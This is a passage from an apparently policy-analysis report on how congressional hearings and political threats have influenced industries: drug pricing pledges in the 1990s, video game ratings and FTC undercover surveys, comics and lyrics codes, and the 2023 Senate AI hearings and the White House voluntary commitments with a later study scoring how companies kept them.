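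This looks like a focal point that legislators did not choose. General inflation had not been above 4% since the summer of 1991. The only relevant 4.2% that Ellison and Wolfram found was the rise in drug producers' own prices in 1992, which the association's president quoted in a speech that March. The companies apparently took the previous year's increase in their own prices as the standard for restraint. A company could still keep its average increase within the pledge, because three-quarters of the prices did not change in those six months.

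Companies that sold more to the elderly were more likely to use the 4.2% figure, though this result is significant only at the 10% level. Patent life made no difference. In the same months of 1992, companies that sold more to the elderly had been more likely to make larger price increases. That reversal is better evidence of political pressure than the slowdown, because a lasting difference between the companies' products would have produced the same pattern in both years.

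Most buyers, however, pay less than the list price because hospitals and pharmacies negotiate discounts. Ellison and Wolfram also had data on the prices that buyers of antibiotics actually paid. Some of those price changes clustered too, but far less clearly. They also varied unusually little from drug to drug, but they had varied just as little in the six months before. The companies may have tried to restrain real prices and found it difficult with so many products and customers. Or they may have been interested mainly in what Ellison and Wolfram call "window dressing", since politicians could see list prices but usually not the discounts.

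Oil companies behaved similarly in the late 1970s. According to research by Erfle and McMillan that Ellison and Wolfram describe, large domestic producers were more likely to cut the price of home heating oil, relative to the oil they sold to power companies, when the evening news was covering the price shock heavily. Home heating oil is sold to householders, who watch the news and vote, and in both industries firms showed the most restraint where the public could see it.

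### How much of the slowdown was political

Among the best-selling drugs, the average monthly price increase was about 0.3 percentage points lower in 1993–94 than in 1989–91, or more than three points a year. In an earlier analysis of mostly the same data, the two economists estimated that differences in political vulnerability explained only 10 to 15% of that fall. They treated this as a minimum because their method compares more vulnerable companies with less vulnerable ones, so it cannot detect pressure that slowed every company's price increases equally. In 1993, when the pledge was at its height, they found hardly any difference between the two groups, a result the method would produce if every company kept the pledge or if the pledge had no effect.

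The main confounder is the growth of managed care, in which insurers bargain over drug prices. The share of retail drug sales paid for by insurers and other third parties, excluding Medicaid, doubled from 28% in 1990 to 57% in 1996. Managed care would have slowed price increases even without political pressure. But it cannot easily explain why the companies that sold most to the elderly switched to price increases of 4.2% in 1993, unless insurers bargained harder with those companies that year.

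Generic manufacturers offer another comparison, because politicians were targeting the branded companies. In one large class of antibiotics, generic prices fell slightly more sharply than branded prices during the reform debate. This is weak evidence against a political explanation, because branded companies made many of the generic antibiotics themselves, and cheaper branded drugs would have put pressure on generic prices.

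The same two economists also looked at prices going back to 1985 for effects of laws that Congress had passed, and found little or no effect. From January 1991, for example, drug makers had to give Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, their best price or about 15% off the average, whichever was lower. The press expected companies to raise other customers' prices in response. The prices of the antibiotics they examined showed no obvious change, although another economist, Fiona Scott Morton, found an increase for heart drugs. These results don't show that threats work better than laws, because the Medicaid rule covered one group of buyers, while the threat in 1993 covered the whole business.

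Ellison and Wolfram found little evidence that the most affected companies raised their prices to catch up between the reform's failure and 1996. This is a little surprising, because a company that had held prices down only to prevent a law should have raised them once the threat passed. The restraint may have become a habit, or customers may have got used to it. But insurers were also bargaining harder by then, so the companies might have been unable to catch up even if they had wanted to.

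If slower price increases counted as a safeguard, the industry would reach the fourth step of the outcome scale and arguably the fifth, because the slowdown lasted and outside economists measured it. The drug maker Eli Lilly supported Ellison's work through a grant to a research institute. The companies' own explanation is also fairly strong evidence of cause. In a formal request to the Department of Justice, their association said that threatened regulation was the reason for the programme and that the programme would end if the president's plan passed.

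But the threat came from a president with a detailed plan and a Congress that seemed likely to pass it, so no one can say how much speeches or hearings would have achieved on their own. Merck's 1990 pledge comes closest to a response to complaints alone, and for more than two years no other major company made one.

Other industries have cut prices under a smaller threat. Ellison and Wolfram cite work by Stango, who found that after legislators threatened to cap credit card interest rates, larger card issuers were more likely than smaller ones to lower their rates. Announcements of these cuts raised the share prices of both the issuers that made them and their competitors, as one would expect if one company's restraint protected the whole industry from a cap.

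### Whether hearings stop a problem coming back

The best statistics on hearings concern government agencies. For *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein (2018) collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies, which he calls infractions, that appeared between 1991 and 2012 in auditors' reports and on the editorial pages of two national newspapers. For each one, he checked whether Congress held a hearing on it within a year, and whether a similar criticism of the same agency appeared in the year after that.

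A House hearing in February 2002 shows that political pressure can have mixed results. After failed Firestone tyres had caused more than a hundred deaths, Congress ordered the federal road safety agency to build a database of reported defects and to require tyre-pressure warnings in new cars. The agency fell behind on both, and House members criticised the delays at the hearing. It finished the first phase of the database within the year and used it to order a recall in 2004. But its tyre-pressure rule would have let carmakers monitor a single tyre. A court struck the rule down, and officials were still working on a replacement in September 2004.

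Committees do not choose subjects at random, so Feinstein paired each infraction that led to a hearing with a similar one that did not. Both infractions in a pair had to involve the same kind of problem in the same two-year Congress and be close in other respects, such as newspaper attention and the political distance between the agency and Congress. Infractions recurred 40.9% of the time without a hearing and 33.3% of the time with one, so hearings prevented about eight recurrences per 100 infractions, a relative reduction of 18.5%.

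That effect is larger than a skeptic of hearings would predict, but it is less certain for the most politically charged infractions, where the estimated reduction was 14.6% but could have been zero. Committees may also prefer problems that an agency can fix quickly, so that members can claim credit. Pairing would not fully remove that bias, because Feinstein had no direct measure of how hard each problem was to solve.

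This figure is weak evidence about AI companies for two reasons. First, Congress writes an agency's budget and can rewrite its powers, so an agency head has more to fear from an angry committee than a chief executive does. Second, the figure measures whether criticism resumed, not whether harm fell. Criticism could stop because an agency improved its paperwork enough to satisfy its auditors, or because an editorial writer moved on to another subject. Even in the tyre case, the data record whether auditors complained again about the database, not whether fewer tyres failed.

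### What shareholders learn from legislators

For companies, researchers have more often measured how investors react. Bianchi, Gomez Cram and Kung (2021), in *Using Social Media to Identify the Effects of Congressional Viewpoints*, gathered 11,602 tweets in which members of Congress expressed an opinion about one of 454 companies. They scored each tweet from critical to supportive by counting positive and negative words, then looked at the company's share price from one minute before the tweet to five minutes after. Other news is unlikely to affect the price in so short a time, and the results held when they controlled for news reports and earnings announcements.

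A tweet that was one standard deviation more critical (a typical difference in tone) lowered the share price by about 0.02% within minutes and 0.08% over a day. For a company worth $100 billion, that is roughly $20 million and $80 million. The price did not recover over the following days. Each drop came from a single politician's tweet of a sentence or two, and was small for a large company, whose shares often move by more than 1% in a day.

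Most of the effect came from tweets that revealed something about future legislation. The effect was larger on the days of committee meetings, particularly when the politician tweeting sat on the committee. Other tweets about companies had a smaller, barely detectable effect. This fits Gersen and Posner's account of resolutions as signals, since investors seem to have cared much less about a politician's disapproval when it gave them no information about future law.

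In *Market reactions to non-market strategy*, Ridge, Ingram and colleagues (2019) studied 622 appearances before Congress by representatives of Fortune 500 companies between 2004 and 2014. Share prices rose rather than fell around the testimony, by more than the market would explain. The rise was larger when the witness was senior, and seniority helped more when members of Congress took a negative tone. The University of Arkansas' *How Investors React to Congressional Testimony* (2019) attributes this to investors looking into the details after a hostile hearing, which often reassures them that the company will get through it.

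There are at least two other explanations. First, Cuny, Kim and Mehta (2022), in *Political Costs and Strategic Corporate Communication*, point out that Ridge and colleagues did not cover the whole period between the announcement of a hearing and the hearing itself. Share prices may have fallen when investors heard that Congress had summoned the company, then recovered when the hearing went better than they had feared. Second, many invitations are favours. Cuny and colleagues found that when an industry appeared at only one or two hearings in a year, the companies testifying were more likely to operate in the committee chair's state and had donated more to the chair. An average over 622 appearances combines these friendly hearings with hostile ones.

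A share price reflects the profit investors expect. It can fall because they expect a company to build an expensive safeguard, or rise because they expect it to avoid building one. A chief executive whose company's shares rise after a hostile hearing learns that shareholders see little need for the company to change.

### Advertising to the committee's voters

Cuny and colleagues studied what companies do after Congress has questioned their industry repeatedly. They looked for industries whose large companies had testified at three or more hearings in a year, since one or two might be favours or fact-finding. They then compared advertising in American counties represented by a member of a committee that had held the hearings with advertising in all other counties. A company repairing its reputation with customers would advertise in both, so only worry about legislators would give it a special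 reason to spend more where the committee's members face re-election.

In the year after the hearings, the industry's advertising rose by 8.6% in the committee members' counties and by 3.7% in the other counties. The study's headline figure of 132% is the 4.9-point difference divided by 3.7. The difference averaged about $59,000 per industry in each county, or $6.2 million across a state with 105 counties, such as Kansas. It was larger in election years and when the hearings contained more talk of legislation. By the third year after the hearings, the increase had disappeared.

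The result held when Cuny and colleagues excluded counties where the companies had their headquarters or main operations. They needed this check because politicians may join committees that matter to companies in their own districts, where those companies would advertise anyway. The data cover whole industries from 2015 to 2019, so they cannot show whether the companies that testified were the ones that bought the advertisements. They also record how much an industry spent but not what the advertisements said. The published version, *Political costs and strategic corporate communication* (Cuny, Kim and Mehta, 2026), reports the same 132% and adds that companies use this advertising as a substitute for lobbying.

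In their example of the practice, Facebook ran advertisements in 2018 after Congress questioned Mark Zuckerberg about privacy. The advertisements promised that "From now on, Facebook will do more to keep you safe." The advertising figures would be the same whether Facebook then rebuilt its handling of personal data or did nothing further. On the outcome scale, a general promise like that is only words, because it names no measure that anyone could look for.

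The drug companies' response differed in that outsiders could check it, at least for list prices. Both the pledges and the prices were public, so a pharmacist or researcher could compare a drug's price in 1992 with its price in 1993 and see whether the company had kept its word. AI developers' promises about safeguards are usually public, but their conduct often is not. Outsiders can test a chatbot's age limit by trying to get past it, but they have no published figure for how well a developer isolates its models during testing.

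Advertising may also reduce a company's need to change its conduct. If a few million dollars of advertising in Kansas lowered the chance of a law as much as a safeguard would, the company would have less reason to pay for the safeguard as well. Cuny and colleagues did not test whether the advertising prevented legislation, but the companies that bought it presumably thought it might.

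## Video game ratings after the 1993 and 1994 Senate hearings

Two senators held hearings on violent video games in 1993 and 1994, and within a year the industry had a rating system. From 2000 to 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, sent teenagers into shops to test whether the ratings kept them from buying violent games. Games are therefore a better test of the effect of hearings than drug prices, where the main threat came from a president and list prices were an incomplete measure.

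### A hearing, a bill and a promise

On December 9, 1993, Democratic senators Joseph Lieberman and Herbert Kohl questioned game makers at a Senate hearing. Lieberman showed scenes from two games, and Education Week (1993) described them. In Mortal Kombat, a player could finish off an opponent by ripping out his heart. In Night Trap, hooded men attacked sorority members with a tool for sucking their blood.

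Hours before the senators spoke that day, a coalition of more than 100 companies announced that it would develop a voluntary rating system. It offered few details and gave itself a year to settle the rest. The companies were trying to head off a mandatory federal system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Video Game Executives Aren’t Kidding Around With Ratings System* (1993). The senators still deserve some credit for the announcement, because the companies already knew what the senators wanted.

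Lieberman wanted more than labels and told the companies to "stop producing the worst of this junk". Kohl added, "If you don't do something about the problem, we will." Nintendo and Sega, the rival console makers, spent part of the hearing attacking each other. Nintendo's Howard Lincoln said Night Trap would never appear on a Nintendo system, while Sega's Bill White defended such games as entertainment for adults. Lincoln also argued that ratings would achieve little unless self-regulation covered advertisers and retailers too, which turned out to be true of retailers.

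Senators Lieberman, Kohl and Byron Dorgan introduced a bill on February 3, 1994. The U.S. Senate's *Video Game Rating Act of 1994* (1994) proposed a five-member federal commission that would spend a year working with the industry on voluntary ratings. The commission could then write rules requiring companies to tell buyers about violence and sex in their games. It would close 90 days after finding the voluntary ratings good enough, or at the end of 1996 at the latest. Companies therefore knew what would end the threat, which means a low *p1* in the threat model. The bill also exempted joint work on ratings from antitrust law. Four months earlier, the Department of Justice had refused drug makers an exemption for their price pledge.

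The bill's one-year deadline would have run from enactment, but Congress never passed the bill. The effective deadline was Christmas, by which Jack Heistand, speaking for the industry's rating committee at a second hearing on March 4, 1994, promised to have a system in place. Lieberman replied that two subcommittees would watch the industry over the next few months and "keep your feet to the fire", as the Los Angeles Times' *Video Game Industry Vows to Develop Rating System* (1994) reported.

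Officials from Wal-Mart, Toys "R" Us and Babbage's promised at the same hearing not to stock unrated games in the coming holiday season. The promise may have worried publishers more than the bill did, since Wal-Mart and Toys "R" Us were the country's two largest game retailers.

### Two schemes for one shelf

The industry met its deadline, but with two rating systems instead of one. Nintendo, Sega and ten other companies had formed a trade body, the Interactive Digital Software Association, which presented its system at a third hearing on July 29, 1994. The association had set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), where panels of three people would review the most extreme material in each game and assign the game to one of five age groups. The "Mature" (M) rating meant 17 and older. The board could fine publishers that hid such material, or bar them from selling the game.

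Makers of computer games, who belonged to a different association, announced their own rating system the same day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Video Game Makers Unveil Consumer Rating System* (1994), publishers would fill in a questionnaire and attest that their answers were honest, but nobody would view the game itself. The labels would rate violence, nudity and language from 1 to 4 but give no ages. Supermarket News' *Rating System Gets 2 Senators Votes* reported that the association chose a separate system because it didn't want companies with competing platforms to control the body that rated its members' games.

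The senators disliked having two systems, and so did Wal-Mart, whose representative pointed out that the same game could get different ratings on a console and a computer. An aide to Lieberman said the senators thought a single system should closely resemble the ESRB's. By 2000, ESRB ratings appeared on all console games and nearly all computer games. The senators may have made the ESRB's system a focal point, but it was also more likely to win because its backers had 60 to 80% of the market and the rival association had 6%.

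Some labels would have appeared without any hearing. Sega already had its own ratings, which it agreed to convert to a shared system, and analysts thought ratings would help the business as it expanded into new markets. But Sega and Nintendo agreed on little else, and it is hard to see why they would have adopted a shared system with outside raters that year without pressure from the senators. The same senators were behind both the hearings and the bill, and Lieberman promised to drop the bill once the ratings were running, so nobody can say what the hearings would have achieved alone.

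The companies mostly ignored Lieberman's other demand. In 2008, four of the ten best-selling console games carried an M rating.

### What a teenager could buy

The ratings did not by themselves stop children from buying games meant for older players. Retailers had promised the senators that they would stock rated games and explain the ratings to customers, but they had not promised to refuse sales based on age. In July 1994, a Wal-Mart official said that requiring proof of age for each purchase would probably be "cumbersome".

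In June 1999, after the shootings at Columbine High School, President Clinton asked the FTC to study how companies marketed violent entertainment to children. Members of Congress had called for a similar study. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2000) includes an undercover survey in which unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds tried to buy an M-rated game at 380 game shops. They succeeded 85% of the time. Four chains had promised the ESRB that they would do their best not to sell such games to under-17s, and had received certificates to display. The children still bought a game in 64 of the 79 shops (81%) belonging to chains with such restrictions.

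Since 1995, the publishers' trade body had barred them from aiming advertisements for M-rated games at younger children. The FTC asked 11 companies for their marketing plans and found that ten had done so anyway. In one plan, the company gave the target market as 17 to 34 because of the M rating, but wrote that "the true target is males 12-34". The FTC found no case in which the trade body had fined anyone or withdrawn a rating over a breach of its rules on displaying ratings.

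Six years after the hearings, the labels had reached the top of the outcome scale because they had lasted and an outside agency had confirmed that publishers put them on packages. The rules meant to give the labels some effect had mostly not been put into practice. The FTC asked Congress to continue its oversight but recommended no new law, partly because the First Amendment limits what government can do about the content of games.

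It repeated the survey seven times:

| Survey | Children able to buy M-rated games | Children able to buy music with a parental advisory label |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% | 90% |
| 2003 | 69% | 83% |
| 2005–06 | 42% | 76% |
| 2008 | 20% | 56% |
| 2009 | 20% | 72% |
| 2010–11 | 13% | 64% |
| 2012 | 13% | 47% |

Cinemas started from a better position and improved less. In 2000, about half sold unaccompanied children tickets to R-rated films. The share was 35% in 2008, according to KIDS FIRST!'s *Undercover Shoppers Find It Increasingly Difficult for Children to Buy M-Rated Games*. The FTC found that it fell to 24% by 2012, after rising slightly in the previous survey. DVD sellers let 54% of children buy R-rated films in 2009 and 30% in 2012.

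### Why shops changed so late

In 1994, retailers had little reason to refuse to sell mature-rated games to children, and nobody tracked how often they sold them. The FTC began tracking these sales in 2000, and legislators asked it for further reports. Members of the Senate Commerce Committee, including its chairman, John McCain, requested the follow-up report of April 2001. The congressional appropriations committees and 18 House members requested another in 2002.

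FTC monitoring changed little at first. In December 2001, the agency praised game producers' progress but found that retailers had made few changes. The share of children who could buy an M-rated game fell by 16 percentage points between 2000 and 2003, then by 49 points between 2003 and 2008.

The steep fall in sales to children came as retailers stopped leaving cashiers to decide whether to check a buyer's age. By 2009, seven of the eight big game retailers that the FTC contacted had tills that prompted cashiers to ask for photo identification whenever they scanned an M-rated game. Most of the eight also belonged to an ESRB council that sent undercover shoppers twice a year. According to the FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009), these retailers had built "a robust system" of age checks. National chains changed sooner than small shops. In the FTC's 2005–06 survey, children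 could buy M-rated games at 35% of national sellers and 63% of local and regional ones.

The FTC also published results by chain. In 2009, it singled out Toys "R" Us, which had sold M-rated games to 44% of the children. In the next survey, the figure was 10%. That figure is based on only 31 visits, and a chain with an unusually bad result will often do better next time by luck. Still, a drop that large suggests that the company responded to the report.

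Retailers also had a legal reason to improve. In 2001, Lieberman introduced a bill against marketing adult-rated entertainment to under-17s, which the Hoover Institution saw as a possible break with the tradition of self-regulation. A later federal bill would have punished retailers directly, with a penalty of $5,000 or 500 hours of community service for each repeat sale of an M-rated game to a minor, according to Game Developer, a trade site. Several cities and states passed their own restrictions, which the industry challenged in court.

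Good survey results were useful in those fights. The industry had defeated California's law on violent games in the lower courts. When the state asked the Supreme Court to uphold the law, the case file included the FTC's 2009 findings on how often shops turned children away. The Court struck the law down in June 2011. It noted that parents already had ratings and other tools to help them, according to Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog.

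After that ruling, retailers had much less to fear from legislators. In the FTC's last survey, conducted about a year later, between April and June 2012, children could still buy M-rated games only 13% of the time, the same as before. Target refused all 37 of its young shoppers. The safeguard therefore remained in place after the main legal threat had ended, at least for a year. By then the prompts were already in the tills, so removing the safeguard would have taken effort.

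Scrutiny by itself achieved little in music sales. The FTC monitored music sellers for as long as it monitored game sellers, often in the same stores. In the 2010–11 survey, Target sold M-rated games to 8% of the children who tried to buy them and labelled CDs to 77%. Its cashiers plainly knew how to ask for identification, but the label on CDs gave no age, and the artist and record company decided whether to use it. Most of the music retailers that the FTC contacted in 2009 had no age limit. Kmart and Borders did, but children found it just as easy to buy labelled CDs there. The music figures also got worse between 2008 and 2009, so an improvement in one survey did not guarantee another.

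The surveys measured only whether a child could buy a game in a shop. In 2000, 83% of parents told the FTC that an adult bought the games, alone or with the child, which meant that many children did not have to buy games on their own. By 2009, children could also get games without going to a shop. All six retail websites the FTC tested would sell an M-rated game to someone paying with a gift card, which a child could buy with cash, and the ESRB had not rated most mobile games.

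### Comics and song lyrics

Comic book publishers had gone much further in 1954. Their trade association had written a code in 1948, but only a third of publishers followed it. A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held hearings in April and June 1954 on whether comics were corrupting children. The industry, then selling about 1.2 billion comics a year, announced a new code on October 26, according to the Library of Congress (2022).

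Under the new code, censors paid by the industry read comics before publication, and only those that passed could carry a seal of approval. This was stricter than anything legislators had required. The subcommittee warned of "other ways and means" if self-regulation failed, according to History Matters, a history teaching site. But its interim report, published in March 1955, after the code took effect, advised the industry to set its own standards of good taste and did not call for government censorship.

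The industry also had a commercial motive, because bad publicity was hurting sales, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The Comics Code's censors worked for nearly 60 years, the historian Amy Kiste Nyberg writes, and its seal disappeared only in 2011. Under the code, crime and horror comics dwindled for adults as well as for children. An industry frightened by senators can therefore adopt excessive safeguards and keep them long after those senators have gone.

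The Senate Commerce Committee's September 1985 hearing on rock lyrics, held without a bill under consideration, produced much less. Record companies agreed to warn parents about explicit lyrics, and in 1991 they began using the black-and-white parental advisory label. The label was inexpensive and lasted, but FTC surveys show that for most of the next two decades it did little to stop teenagers from buying the records.

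### Which of the games' advantages AI shares

In *Self-Regulation and the Media* (1999), the legal scholar Angela Campbell reviewed self-regulation in broadcasting, advertising, comics, films and games, and concluded that it rarely lives up to the claims made for it. She identified five factors that may decide whether it works: industry incentives, the government's ability to regulate, measurable standards, public participation and industry structure. The games industry did well on most of these, so its case is a poor guide to what hearings usually achieve.

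Lieberman and Kohl asked for ratings, a simple request because anyone could see whether a box had one and publishers did not have to change their games. An age limit on romantic role-play with a chatbot is nearly as easy to define, though it does change the product. A request to "contain dangerous models" is much harder to define, because legislators and developers could argue for months about which models are dangerous and what counts as containment.

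The system was also cheap. The trade body spent a little over $1 million developing it and charged $500 for each game. Submitting all of the roughly 2,500 titles released each year would have cost publishers about $1.25 million, or one dollar in every 4,000 of the industry's roughly $5 billion in annual game sales. Some AI safeguards, such as a warning or a parental control, are comparably cheap for a frontier developer, but a three-month launch delay for testing is not.

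Frontier developers are fewer than game publishers, so they should find it easier to agree on a common rule, but they have no retailer like Wal-Mart to enforce it. A publisher that refused to have its games rated in 1994 would have lost its place in the country's most important stores, whatever Congress did. AI developers sell mostly through their own websites and apps. App stores are the closest equivalent to those retailers, and Apple was already giving games age ratings in 2009. But app stores have no control over models that a developer uses only inside the company, which is where a failure of containment would happen.

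The 1994 bill was a credible but fairly mild threat. ProPublica's *Video Game Rating Act of 1994* lists 19 cosponsors for the House version, and the bill's harshest measure was a temporary commission that could order companies to inform their customers. The industry still took it seriously, perhaps because complying cost so little. Legislators would presumably need a bigger threat to get an AI developer to meet an expensive request, and they would need to say as clearly as Lieberman did what would make them withdraw it.

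The FTC needed only a teenager with some money to test a shop. In 2000, four chains had certificates announcing their commitment to parents, and without these test visits the certificates would have looked like a success. Researchers can test a chatbot's age limit almost as easily as the FTC tested shops, but to test how a developer isolates its models they need the company's permission and usually its help.

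## The 2023 Senate hearings and the voluntary commitments that followed

On May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The senators mostly asked him what they should want, unlike the senators who questioned game makers in 1993, who already knew. Nine weeks after the Altman hearing, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their new models and guard them against theft. The White House was already talking to the companies before the hearing, so the senators may not deserve credit for those promises.

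### What senators and witnesses proposed

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened it with a recording of his cloned voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then said that companies should have to test their systems, disclose known risks and let independent researchers examine them (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He also suggested scorecards resembling nutrition labels, bans on the riskiest uses, and liability for harm.

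Most of that would have needed a statute. Blumenthal's direct request to the companies was much vaguer. He told them, "The AI industry doesn't have to wait for Congress," and hoped they would take the kind of voluntary action he thought social media companies had failed to take.

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Their answers differed a good deal:

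| Witness | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | An agency to license models above a set level of capability; compulsory tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself and escaping; independent audits |
| Gary Marcus, New York University | A safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs; an agency that could recall products; money for safety research |
| Christina Montgomery, IBM | Rules for the riskiest uses of AI instead of for the technology itself; disclosure of training data and performance; impact assessments |

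Kennedy then asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman replied, "I love my current job," and offered to recommend other people.

Senator Lindsey Graham wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences, as the government does for nuclear power plants, and was baffled that IBM did not want one. According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker also supported a federal AI agency. Support came from both parties, so a company watching the hearing could reasonably have concluded that a licensing law had become more likely.

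In the terms of the threat model, the 2023 hearing may have raised *p0*, the chance of a law if firms did nothing, but it gave them little idea of how to lower *p1*, the chance of a law if they acted. In 1993 Lieberman had asked for a rating system and promised to drop his bill once it was running. The senators in 2023 had no licensing bill to drop and had not agreed on what would satisfy them.

Senator Marsha Blackburn made one of the most specific requests of the day. She asked Altman to commit not to train models on songwriters' copyrighted work without their consent. He replied that Jukebox, the music model she had mentioned, was only a research release, and later said that creators should benefit from the technology. He never made the commitment, so his response rates as "words only" on the outcome scale.

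### What the White House was already negotiating

On May 4, twelve days before the hearing, Vice President Kamala Harris and other senior officials met the heads of four AI developers: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Satya Nadella of Microsoft (White House, 2023), and Sundar Pichai of Google. GovCon Wire, a trade news site, reported that Harris told them they had a responsibility to make their products safe and that she looked forward to follow-up "in the weeks to come".

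In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) told the senators about these talks and wrote that OpenAI looked forward to working with the administration "to announce meaningful steps" against the risks of AI. So OpenAI was expecting some kind of joint announcement before any senator had questioned him.

The announcement came on July 21. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) set out. The companies promised to:

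1. test models for dangerous abilities, with help from outside experts;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people tell when AI has made an image or a recording;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
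8. build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

Much of this was familiar from May, because OpenAI had told the Senate that it was already doing it:

| Measure | Who raised it in May | OpenAI's practice before the hearing | In the July commitments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by outsiders before release | Blumenthal, Altman, Marcus | Outside experts had tested GPT-4 | Yes |
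| Publishing a model's weaknesses | Blumenthal, Altman | It had published a report on GPT-4's risks | Yes |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Altman, in writing | It had launched a bounty programme in April | Yes |
| Protection against theft by insiders | Altman, in writing | It had controls to prevent and detect copying | Yes |
| A licence for powerful models | Graham, Altman, Marcus | None | No |
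| Liability for harm | Blumenthal, Graham | None | No |

The voluntary commitments resemble what OpenAI was already doing more than what senators wanted. Labels for AI-generated content are a partial exception. Altman supported them at the hearing, but the only related work his written testimony mentioned was research OpenAI had done with two universities.

The commitments were also narrower than they sounded, because those that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and everything else then on the market. When the companies signed, they therefore made no new promise about testing the products people were already using.

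All four companies whose chief executives attended the White House meeting signed the voluntary commitments in July, while IBM, which had testified to the Senate, did not sign until a second round in September. This is what one would expect if the White House, and not the subcommittee, had persuaded them. The comparison is rough, though, because it covers only a handful of companies, and the administration may have approached the makers of the best-known chatbots first.

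Congress still had some influence, because a company has more reason to make a promise to the president if it expects a law. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect, and the White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations. Neither statement would have made much sense without the prospect of legislation. But the request came from the White House, which had no clear way to punish a company that broke its commitments, as the public radio station WFDD reported at the time.

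### How much of it the companies could show

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of these promises. It scored all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024: the first seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

The researchers began by breaking the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they called indicators. The seventh commitment shows how much interpretation this took. Its title concerns research on risks to society, but in its text the companies also make several general promises, which the researchers turned into four questions:

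- Does the company empower its trust and safety teams?
- Does it advance AI safety research?
- Does it take steps to advance privacy?
- Does it take steps to protect children?

To earn the first point, a company had to identify such a team publicly and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did. The point for protecting children was easier to earn. Meta received it for working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps without deducting any for contrary conduct, and they doubted whether such vague promises meant much.

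Two of the researchers scored every company on every question, 480 judgements in all, using only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024. They initially agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

The average company scored about 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. No company could show that it had kept every promise. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

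| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and audio | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

The 92% is inflated because companies that make no images or audio automatically received full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

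The 17% average is also uncertain. It assumes that 11 companies scored zero on the security of model weights, as the study's text states, but the study's table of scores gives full marks to one of them, Palantir. If the table is right, ten companies scored zero and the average is 23%. Either average is very low for such an important safeguard, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without any of the developer's restrictions.

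All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market those models. Far fewer could show that they rewarded people for finding flaws. The drug makers behaved similarly in 1993, when their restraint was clearest in the prices that politicians could see.

#### Silence counts as failure

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to explain in detail how it guards its weights. But some could clearly have disclosed more, since at least one company satisfied each security question.

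OpenAI's score shows how this scoring can go wrong. The study gave it no point for having a programme to detect insider threats, although Altman had told the Senate in writing that OpenAI designed its security with insiders in mind and monitored for attempts to copy its models. The researchers may have found his statement insufficient or not come across it. His testimony deserves more weight than a blog post would, but it doesn't show that the controls worked.

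#### Nobody measured the starting point

The study cannot show that the commitments changed anything, because it has no record of what each company was doing before it signed or would have done without signing. The researchers' automated searches covered anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first commitments. OpenAI's bounty programme of April 2023 could therefore count towards a commitment the company made in July.

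Comparing the companies does not show whether the commitments changed their practices either. The July 2023 signers scored 69% on average and the September signers 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so the two months between them are unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspected that the July group's practices already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Companies that already cared about safety were probably more likely to join both the July group and the Forum.

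A simple remedy would have been to make each company report, six months after signing, what it had changed. The researchers recommend something similar. They praise Anthropic for a public page that lists its commitments beside its actions, although such a page is only the company's own account.

On the outcome scale, the testing that OpenAI and Anthropic could document counts as an implemented safeguard. For most companies, the promise to protect model weights can only be rated as an announced change, the third step. These ratings don't show how much the White House, let alone the Senate, contributed to either outcome.

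### Nine forums and a roadmap

Congress did not draw up its own list until 2024. In the autumn of 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine closed-door forums on AI with more than 150 invited experts. The first, on September 13, brought Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia together with union and civil rights leaders. Senators moderated the discussion.

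A closed forum has some advantages over a hearing. Executives can admit uncertainty without it appearing on the news, and rivals hear the same requests at the same time. But outsiders have no record of any agreement, and campaigners lose the easy publicity that makes hearings useful to them.

The four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published their conclusions in May 2024 as a roadmap for legislation. They addressed most of it to Senate committees, which they encouraged to consider laws on subjects ranging from children's safety to space debris. They also proposed that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research.

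They also encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that fell short of industry standards. They wanted developers to improve the marking of AI-generated election content before that year's election.

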